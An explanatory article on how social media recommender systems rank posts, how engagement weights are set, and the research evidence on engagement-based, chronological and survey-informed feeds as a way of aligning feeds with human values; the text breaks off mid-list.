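# Steering social media recommendation algorithms toward human values: objectives, incentives and independent research

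## How does a social media feed choose what to show?

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts in an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Early feeds mostly listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The large platforms now use recommender systems, software that selects and orders the items each user sees. These systems rank posts mainly by how likely the user is to react to them. Researchers, lawmakers and some of the engineers who build feeds have asked whether the same software could serve other goals, such as users' well-being or a less hostile public debate. Their options depend on how these systems work, and nearly every part of a system runs each time a user refreshes the feed.

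### One refresh

Before a user opens the app, moderators and their software have already removed posts that break the platform's rules. When the user refreshes the feed, the recommender system gathers candidates. This step trades accuracy for speed because the pool may hold billions of items. It usually produces a few hundred to a few thousand candidates, according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023), a survey by people from universities, non-profits and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. A slower, more accurate model then scores each candidate for that user. A final step compares the high scorers with one another, so that the user does not get ten posts in a row on one topic from one source.

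X's pipeline is the best illustration because X has published more of its code than its rivals. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt the 2023 version. That version collected roughly 1,500 candidate posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model narrowed these down. A large neural network then took in several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, and estimated the probability that the user would like the post, reply to it, repost it, click through to the author's profile, and so on. Networks of this kind learn from logs of what people did with earlier posts. These logs rarely record what people thought of the posts afterwards.

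A feed filters posts both before and after scoring them. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code as it stood after a 2025 update and found a hard 48-hour limit on a post's age, a check for posts the user had already seen, and optional later filters for spam, gore and adult content. A mixing stage then adds advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

### Turning predictions into a score

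The model's output is a list of probabilities, and a feed needs a single order. The usual solution is a weighted sum:

score = sum, over every reaction k, of (weight of reaction k × predicted probability of reaction k)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a feed has two candidate posts. One is a friend's holiday photo, which the user has a 0.20 chance of liking and a 0.02 chance of commenting on. The other is an angry political post, which the user has a 0.05 chance of liking and a 0.08 chance of commenting on. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15.

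- Friend's photo: (1 × 0.20) + (15 × 0.02) = 0.50
- Angry political post: (1 × 0.05) + (15 × 0.08) = 1.25

The political post ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. For the photo to match the post's score through likes alone, the chance of a like would have to rise to 0.95. Lowering the comment weight is a much quicker way to change the order, because the photo ranks first at any weight below 2.5, with no change to the predictions.

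Engineers can check those predictions against what users go on to do, but they have no such check for the choice between 2.5 and 15. Li and Gao likewise describe estimating reactions as a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction is worth as "a judgment made by the platform". They also point out that adding up the predicted reactions makes them interchangeable at a fixed rate, so enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights. They call this engagement fungibility.

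### Where the weights come from

The weights come partly from company goals and partly from A/B tests, in which a company gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. An engineer who wants to raise the comment weight can try it on a small share of users and watch return visits, time spent and comments written. If the numbers that managers care about improve, the new weight stays. The weight may therefore reflect what improved a business metric in the last test rather than a judgment about the worth of a comment. Weights also change often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that Twitter had already revised its published table of weights once, soon after the 2023 release.

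In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which meant more posts from friends and family, more posts that start conversations, and less passive watching. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 how the company scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or message earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on the relationship between the people involved.

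This was a sensible first guess, since people write comments to friends they care about, but they also write them to strangers who have infuriated them. According to the same documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were moving towards outrage because the new formula rewarded it. The company later cut the weight of the angry-face reaction in stages, and the Washington Post reported that it reached zero in September 2020. Facebook had started with something people value, contact with each other, but it maximised a count of clicks and keystrokes that accompanied such contact only some of the time.

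### The formula X has published

X, then still called Twitter, first released ranking code in March 2023. In that version a reply carried a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. On 10 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports, Elon Musk promised to publish a new version within seven days and to repeat the exercise every four weeks. The code for the rebuilt system came out on 20 January. The fullest release came on 13 August 2026. It made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the signal weights, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), set out the numbers for the Russian site SecurityLab:

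| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open the photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Press "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's reactions, not the number of reactions a post has already received. Readers quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. According to the note, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. On average, the predicted chance of a report therefore lowers a post's score by less than half as much as the predicted chance of a like raises it.

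Under these weights, the angry political post from the invented example still outscores the photo, 0.425 to 0.20, even though X has cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5. The negative terms could reverse that. If the model predicted a 0.1% chance that this user would report the political post, the penalty of 0.234 would lower its score to 0.191, just below the photo's. Alternatively, a 0.5% chance of pressing "not interested" would bring the two almost level. How the formula treats angry posts therefore depends a good deal on whether people who argue under them also tend to report or dismiss them, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

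After computing the sum, the system makes adjustments that do not depend on predicted reactions. Antipov describes a multiplier that shrinks with each further post by the same author, down to a floor of 0.25, and another of 0.75 for accounts the user does not follow. A separate component spreads similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat. Another lifts recent posts by small accounts towards roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth place. These adjustments are editorial choices written as constants, and the company can change them at any time. In July 2026, for example, it began giving priority to posts from mutual followers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*).

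An anonymous guide to the released code, *What's missing*, lists the advertising auction and the prediction model's trained values among the omissions. If that is right, an outsider can compute the score from a given set of probabilities but cannot obtain the probabilities X would assign to a real user. X may also use more than one formula at a time. In the older code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, production settings could differ between experiment groups, and Antipov reports that some of the small-account settings still do. No one outside the company can confirm that it runs the published code.

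### Human values and their stand-ins

People who ask for feeds that serve "human values" can mean almost anything by the phrase. Stray and colleagues use a definition from a branch of design research, in which values are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". They combined four earlier lists with the results of a workshop of about 40 people to list several dozen values, including well-being, privacy, accuracy, self-expression, tolerance, entertainment and tradition. Almost all the workshop participants were based in the United States, a bias the researchers tried to offset with sources from other traditions. They do not claim the list is universal, and its values conflict, as when one person's free expression makes another feel unsafe.

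Engagement is behaviour, produced in the ordinary use of a platform, that somebody thinks correlates with value to the user, the company or others. That correlation may be poor. Platforms rely on engagement because it is plentiful and instant. A feed produces millions of clicks in the time it takes to get one thoughtful answer to the question "was this worth your while?"

A stand-in that tracks value fairly well across all posts can still mislead at the top of a feed. Suppose a post's predicted engagement equals its value to the user plus an unrelated error, and that both vary by the same amount along bell-shaped curves. A post that scores four points above average on engagement will then, on average, be only two points above average in value. The other two points are error. The ranking step makes this worse than it sounds, because it searches thousands of candidates for the highest scores,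 and the highest scores are where the large errors collect. (Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure loses its worth once people make it a target.)

Up to this point, engagement is only a weaker proxy for value, since a high score still predicts above-average value. The more serious problem arises when a quality raises engagement while lowering value, as anger is often suspected of doing. Authors can also learn what the formula rewards and produce more of it, as the parties and publishers in Facebook's documents did. The correlation that held when the engineers chose the signal then no longer holds.

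It can even be unclear whether a signal counts for or against a post. In the invented example, comments are a sign of a quarrel. Li and Gao instead treat replies as a sign of effort and thought, and their data on posts about the 2024 US election give this reading some support. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement on posts linking to credible sources, compared with 33.0% on posts linking to unreliable ones. Both readings are probably right about some replies, but we can't tell which from a count alone.

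### Feeds as an alignment problem

In artificial intelligence research, "alignment" means getting a system to do what people want when nobody can write down exactly what that is. The idea of treating feeds as an alignment problem owes much to *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a 2019 post by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for debate about how to do the most good with limited resources. They argued that companies were putting enormous engineering effort into metrics that are easy to measure but only weakly tied to what users care about. They thought a better-aligned system would aim at what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. They also saw feeds as a place to practice AI safety, because billions of people already use them and mistakes show up quickly.

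Their early estimate of the stakes was very rough. They started from 2.4 billion hours of use a day, or 100 million person-years every year. Assuming that better alignment would improve that time by 1%, they estimated a loss of a million years of healthy life annually. Vendrov said he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for specific harms, such as addiction and radicalisation, was weak. They also saw a danger in partial success, because a system that suppresses anger would also suppress justified anger, such as anger at a botched response to a hurricane.

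Jonathan Stray and co-authors developed the framing in 2021. They looked at cases in which platforms had changed their systems to improve diversity, well-being or accuracy, and found a common method. People label examples of some good or bad quality, and engineers train software to recognise it. The method had worked, but only on one problem at a time, and users were seldom involved. They hoped to borrow methods from alignment research for learning values directly from the people a system affects.

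### Terms for reading the experiments

Researchers can test whether a different ranking does people any good by running a randomised experiment. They assign people to rankings by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the ranking. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that a company runs on its own product. Comparing heavy users with light users can't isolate the effect of the ranking, because the two groups differ in too many other ways. Stray and colleagues note that most studies of social media and well-being cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of everything else on the platform.

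Preregistration guards against presenting a lucky result as a prediction. A team that measures twenty outcomes should expect about one to pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck alone, and it may be tempted to build its paper around that one. Teams that preregister publish their hypotheses, the outcomes they will measure and their planned analysis before they see the results, so readers can tell which findings were predicted.

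Many of the experiments concern affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from issue polarization, which is disagreement about policy. Two people can hold nearly the same views on tax and still detest each other's party. Researchers commonly measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each side from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

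Researchers often report effects in standard deviations so that they can compare results from different scales. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. If thermometer gaps had a standard deviation of 25 degrees (an invented figure) and a new ranking narrowed the average gap by 2.5 degrees, the effect would be 0.1 standard deviations. That would move a person from the middle of the population to a point where about 54% of people have a wider gap.

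## Does ranking by engagement give people what they value?

### The case for engagement

There is a respectable argument for ranking by engagement, despite Facebook's experience with comments. Economists often infer what people value from what they choose instead of asking them, which is called revealed preference. Someone who spends ten minutes reading foreign news has given up that time, whereas a survey respondent can claim to want more of it without giving up anything. Users produce this kind of evidence every time they scroll. Faking it on a large scale is laborious, because a manipulator has to run many accounts that behave like people.

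Platforms can also cite tests of removing the ranking. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* describes a leaked 2014 Facebook report, titled "Feed ranking is good", on tests that let users turn ranking off. Those users spent less time in their feeds, posted less and eventually logged in less often. Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Treated users got randomly chosen posts instead of ranked ones, and overall use fell by 35%. People use these apps voluntarily, so if they use them less without ranking, the ranking was presumably giving them something they wanted.

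### One user, two selves

That last step is the doubtful one, because people don't always do what they want to do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away. (With a bowl of salad, refilling is the safer bet.)

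In this model of feeds, the user has two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and, whenever the impulsive self loses interest, whether to stay. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's benefit. The platform wants to make the user happy, but it can observe only how long the user stays.

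Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which they call moreishness.

At first the reflective self is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each one costs the user W, because the user gets nothing from the item and loses the time. Adding the two phases gives:

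session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, so session length and benefit are both zero. The table uses invented numbers and varies only the moreishness, keeping v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
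|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who tracks session length would see it rise steadily from 10 items to 15, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

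Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If p stays at zero and q rises to about 0.93, the posts hold the reflective self's interest for longer. Sessions again last 14 items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. Someone running an A/B test that measures only session length couldn't tell these two cases apart, and neither could a well-meaning third party who reranked the feed using the same behavioural data.

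Moreishness is also not always bad, since gripping posts are often better posts. Suppose v rises with p, so v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls after that and reaches zero near p = 0.9, when sessions last almost 19 items. In this version, pursuing some engagement helps the user, but maximizing it does harm.

Two of the model's assumptions are open to dispute. In the model, users know what a visit will be worth on average, so they quit as soon as that value drops below zero. Real people could misjudge it and keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off. The model also counts only what benefits the reflective self, but a person who resolves to read more about tax policy may still get real pleasure from football clips. The mathematics shows that more use *can* accompany less benefit, but experiments are needed to measure how often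 this happens on actual platforms.

Critics of engagement ranking often treat three separate claims as one: that it changes what people see, that people would choose different content if they reflected on it, and that it changes their attitudes or well-being. A study can support one of these claims without showing whether the others are true.

### What the ranking changes in the feed

Most experiments compare a platform's ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison on Twitter in February 2023 with 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers separately fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.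 Participants rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from. Because the chronological list reflects whom people chose to follow, a difference between the lists shows what the algorithm adds to those choices.

Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and the gap was 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. The researchers had preregistered these comparisons, and the results held up when GPT-4, a language model, labelled the tweets in place of the participants.

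Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the same platform a few months later, after Twitter had become X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they paid 4,965 active US users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Several hundred of them also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11% of those in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feeds), more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and more liberal posts (33%, compared with 32%). Entertainment accounts gained more from the algorithm than any political category did.

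Because X's owner and ranking formula are particular to X, evidence from other platforms matters. In an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network whose open design lets outsiders build feeds, researchers gave 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), users of the chronological feed saw less contentious material than users of a feed designed to imitate the engagement ranking on X and Meta's platforms. In India, Kalra found that showing users random posts cut their exposure to toxic content by 27%. But these users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they still saw, so their own tastes played a part as well as the ranking.

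Results from Facebook only partly fit this pattern. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 20,000 people took part on each app. On Facebook, the chronological group saw less uncivil content, as the Twitter results would suggest, but also 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. The 69% increase sounds alarming partly because it started from a low base, about 3% of what Facebook users in the comparison group saw.

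Studies by several teams on different platforms provide strong evidence that ranking changes what people see, and the effects are large by the standards of social science. Their direction depends on the platform and the kind of content. A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline, since it favours accounts that post often. Over time it also reflects the algorithm's influence, because people follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one, but comparing them is still useful for measuring what a ranking does.

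### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the finding on untrustworthy sources. Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, partly to hold back news from untrustworthy outlets, so the comparison group used an unusual version of the algorithm for part of the experiment. The 2023 paper had not reported this. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day. They concluded that the measures might account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed, and perhaps for some of the other results.

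The original authors replied in a letter that *Science* published alongside the critique. They had already cautioned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the Meta collaboration, said Facebook had announced changes to its algorithm publicly but the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

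In the original data, the algorithmic feed showed 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, which is the same as the chronological feed showing 69% more. The experiment lasted 90 days, with 50 remaining after election day. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on those 50 days and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 32% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of false election stories may have hidden a drop larger than 24%. Bagchi and colleagues have a stronger case in their broader complaint that researchers preregister their studies while platforms can change what is being studied partway through, without telling anyone exactly what changed or when.

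### What people say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so at least for politics, the feed that held people longer showed them tweets they rated lower. That fits the two-selves model, although the researchers didn't measure how long participants spent on each tweet.

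The researchers then simulated a feed by ranking each person's twenty or so tweets by their stated preferences and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, mostly because it removed posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so people's stated preferences seem to favour content that flatters their own side. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of less hostile ones, most of this problem went away. They had only a small pool of tweets to choose from, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better.

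These ratings come from crowdworkers who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. They judged tweets one after another in a survey, which isn't how people use Twitter. Giving a quick yes or no in a paid survey may take more thought than scrolling, but "reflection" is too strong a word for it.

In a field experiment on user behaviour, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022 to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what they saw. For the next six, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them, without notifying them. Software estimated the share of human raters who would call each text toxic, and the extension hid anything above 0.3, usually in less than half a second. This removed about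 7% of the content and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

The raters were told that a toxic comment is one likely to make you leave a discussion, but hiding toxic material led the treated users to spend 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube. Their time on Twitter did not change detectably. On Facebook, they also saw 27% fewer advertisements and clicked through to 24% fewer comment sections. Some of their time went to other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. Their own posts became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

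Most of the lost engagement was private. Treated users on Facebook gave slightly fewer likes and other visible reactions, an effect of borderline significance, and the researchers found no change on Twitter. This makes sense if people look at quarrels they wouldn't want to endorse. The overall drop in engagement was small, at 0.054 standard deviations. It looks less certain under a stricter calculation that treats each person's days as related, though the Facebook result holds up better.

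A separate survey experiment by the same team, with 4,120 participants, came closer to measuring whether people were better off. Showing people more toxic posts made them 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, even though doing so earned them nothing. The researchers then asked how much payment participants would want for reading similar posts again. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one, though the evidence was only suggestive. They wanted about the same for a merely profane post as for the clean version, and found the profane one more entertaining. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think curiosity is the likely mechanism. Their results suggest that hateful posts can attract engagement even from people who would rather not see them, while swearing may be closer to harmless fun.

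Overall, there is moderate evidence that people would choose differently on reflection, mainly for political and hateful posts. For the rest of the feed, what people click on and what they say they want may be fairly similar.

### Attitudes and well-being

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge, although the chronological feed changed what people saw and cut the time they spent on it. The economist Cunningham (2023) objected that the discussion of this result, which many people took as proof that feeds don't polarize anyone, had hardly any numbers in it. The experiment could rule out effects on affective polarization larger than roughly 0.03 standard deviations, which is small next to the rise of about 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. But it changed each participant's feed for about six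 weeks, on average, before measuring attitudes, while that person's friends, relatives, newspapers and politicians carried on as before. Cunningham's rough guess was that the total effect of social media on society could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would detect.

He still doubted that social media had caused most of the rise in polarization. Polarization in the United States was growing 20 years before these platforms existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. It has not increased consistently in other countries that have social media.

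The timing also limits how much the emergency measures matter here. The average participant answered the questions about attitudes six weeks after the start, a few days after the election, when the measures had been in place only briefly.

The X experiment adds a possible explanation for Meta's null result. At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, and Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned who would switch. They could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off. Turning it on moved opinions to the right, while turning it off changed no political attitude they measured. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's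 president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33% to 41%. On an index of all the policy and news questions, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

The researchers think the difference comes from whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who have used the algorithm for years will already follow accounts it led them to, and turning it off doesn't unfollow those accounts. If Facebook works the same way, the 2020 experiment tested whether the algorithm's past influence wears off within weeks, not whether it had any influence in the first place.

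The explanation is plausible but not proven. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had deliberately chosen it. They were older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for those traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control their own feeds may react differently when they lose that control. The study covered one platform during one summer, and the effects appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. A feed that promoted both sides equally might produce no average shift.

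Neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment changed affective polarization. Milli and colleagues did find that people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the algorithm's tweets, but they did not test whether the feeling lasted. Rankings designed to reduce affective polarization did lower it slightly in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

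A 2018 experiment paid people to leave Facebook for a month, and some researchers cite it as evidence that the platform polarizes its users. Cunningham re-examined the results, leaving out one question about how often participants had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and found that the effect on polarization halved and was no longer statistically significant. The two measures of feelings toward the parties showed no significant change. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of ranking, because participants gave up everything else on Facebook too.

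There is even less evidence on well-being. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on life satisfaction from switching feeds in either direction. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no effect from hiding toxic posts, but only 384 people answered their final survey, and they warn against treating this result as definitive. On Twitter, the tweets the algorithm picked left readers happier than chronological tweets did, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

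## What could a feed optimise instead of engagement?

A platform can pursue other goals without giving up its engagement predictions, because a weighted sum always has room for another term. In the invented example with a weight of 1 on likes and 15 on comments, the friend's photo scored 0.50 and the angry political post 1.25. Suppose another model estimates the probability that this user would call a post worth their time, and its estimates are 0.7 for the photo and 0.3 for the political post. If engineers add this estimate to the score with a weight of w, the totals become:

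- Friend's photo: 0.50 + 0.7w
- Angry political post: 1.25 + 0.3w

The photo comes first if the weight w is above 1.875, because 0.4w then exceeds 0.75. This calculation assumes that somebody has a decent way of producing the figures 0.7 and 0.3.

### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

A platform can find out whether a post was worth someone's time by asking them. It can't ask about every post, so engineers survey a small random sample of views and train a model to predict what everyone else would have said. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how this works for Facebook's short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Engineers reduce the answers to yes or no and train a small model on them. Its inputs include the main model's predictions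 of what the user will do, so it partly learns which combinations of behaviour go with a good answer. Facebook then modestly boosts videos with high predicted scores in the ranking and demotes those with low ones.

Engineers can test the model on survey answers they didn't use to train it. Meta's model classified 71.5% of answers correctly, up from 59.5% for the rule of thumb it replaced. It was right about 63.2% of the videos it labelled a good match.

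Better predictions would need more survey answers, which are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou showed a survey on about 0.5% of video views, and that users clicked on fewer than 2% of those surveys. A million views therefore yield fewer than 100 answers. A network trained on all the data at once would learn very little from them, because records of watching and liking far outnumber them. The team gave the survey answers their own small set of adjustable values inside the network, which the behavioural data can't overwrite. An extra training step then moves the main ranking towards videos that people called satisfying.

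*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop where 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions shared their findings. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the answers. Several platforms had also found that the same model performed differently on different topics, such as cats and politics. This matters because engagement and stated preferences diverge most on politics.

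Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use in recommendations "far from pervasive". Both could be right, since companies that send staff to a workshop on non-engagement signals are probably more interested in these signals than most.

### Choosing the question

Small changes in the wording of a survey question produce different answers. Workshop participants had often seen answers differ widely depending on whether the question was if a post made someone angry or if it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has dealt with this by offering one bad option and four good ones, the last of which was "absolutely outstanding".

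Companies can also choose a question because of the answers it gets. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms tried different wordings until they found one whose answers matched quality measures they already had. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A company can thus use an innocuous question to justify a demotion it already wanted to make.

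*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested whether three survey questions about recommended videos could help predict if a user would come back the next day. It used between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question, from 18 countries. Without any survey answers, the model was right 78% of the time. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" left the figure at 78%, and a question about interests made no significant difference either. Adding answers about how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like this one raised it to 83%.

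People who say they will return unsurprisingly tend to do so, but this doesn't make the question a better measure of value. In the two-selves model, a user who expects to return tomorrow but wishes they wouldn't would truthfully answer "very likely". A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict return visits may end up paying for surveys that only measure return visits.

Bakhshi and colleagues used the predictions more cautiously. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 get a fixed bonus, those below 0.38 lose points in proportion to the shortfall, and the rest keep their original score. They chose the cut-offs so that about 80% of the boosts and 60% of the demotions would agree with what users said. Leaving the middle group alone is sensible when the predictions are this uncertain, but the system still demotes quite a few videos that people would have come back for.

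### Quality scores, and why short tests undersell them

Platforms also score posts for quality regardless of who sees them. For example, YouTube predicts whether a video is sensational tabloid material, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. The scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on the raters' labels, or simple rules about a post's origin.

These scores often conflict with engagement. In 2019, Facebook's analysts found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scale. Participants in the workshop still believed that many quality terms keep users on a platform in the long run. Facebook had tested this by randomly assigning some users to a feed that lacked some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were more active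 than everyone else, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of users who had not received the change.

The experiments that decide whether a feature launches typically run for one or two weeks. In that time, Facebook would have correctly concluded that its clickbait terms were reducing the attention it got from users, and might have removed them. The public evidence consists of leaked documents and executives' accounts, so it probably over-represents the cases somebody found worth telling. Both cases also measure use rather than benefit. Still, they suggest that some of the apparent conflict between quality and a company's interests comes from ending experiments too early.

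### Buttons and settings

Users can also tell a platform what they want by pressing "not interested", muting a word, blocking an account or choosing topics. These explicit controls are always available, unlike surveys, and they change what the person sees. A ranking formula can include them, as X's does by giving mutes and reports large negative weights.

Most platforms at the workshop reported that a low single-digit percentage of their users use controls other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find.

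A platform can still learn a good deal from the few users who press feedback buttons. Facebook built a model to predict how likely a user was to dislike a post, based partly on presses of the small X in the corner. Using it in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. But the people who press these buttons are self-selected, and some are trying to influence what others see. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported tweets to help a cause or their own account. Platforms respond by capping how much each person's presses count, or by scoring users for trustworthiness, which adds another classifier that could go wrong.

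### Scoring posts for a social quality

Surveys and user controls record what people want for themselves, but people are unlikely to report that a post has made them slightly more willing to excuse political violence. To rank posts by effects like this, engineers need to score the posts themselves.

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, developed a method for producing one. They start with a concept that social scientists have already defined and measured, since a questionnaire or coding manual that works for human researchers is usually precise enough to serve as instructions for a language model. Their example is anti-democratic attitudes, which political scientists break down into eight variables:

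- hostility towards the other party
- willingness to accept undemocratic practices
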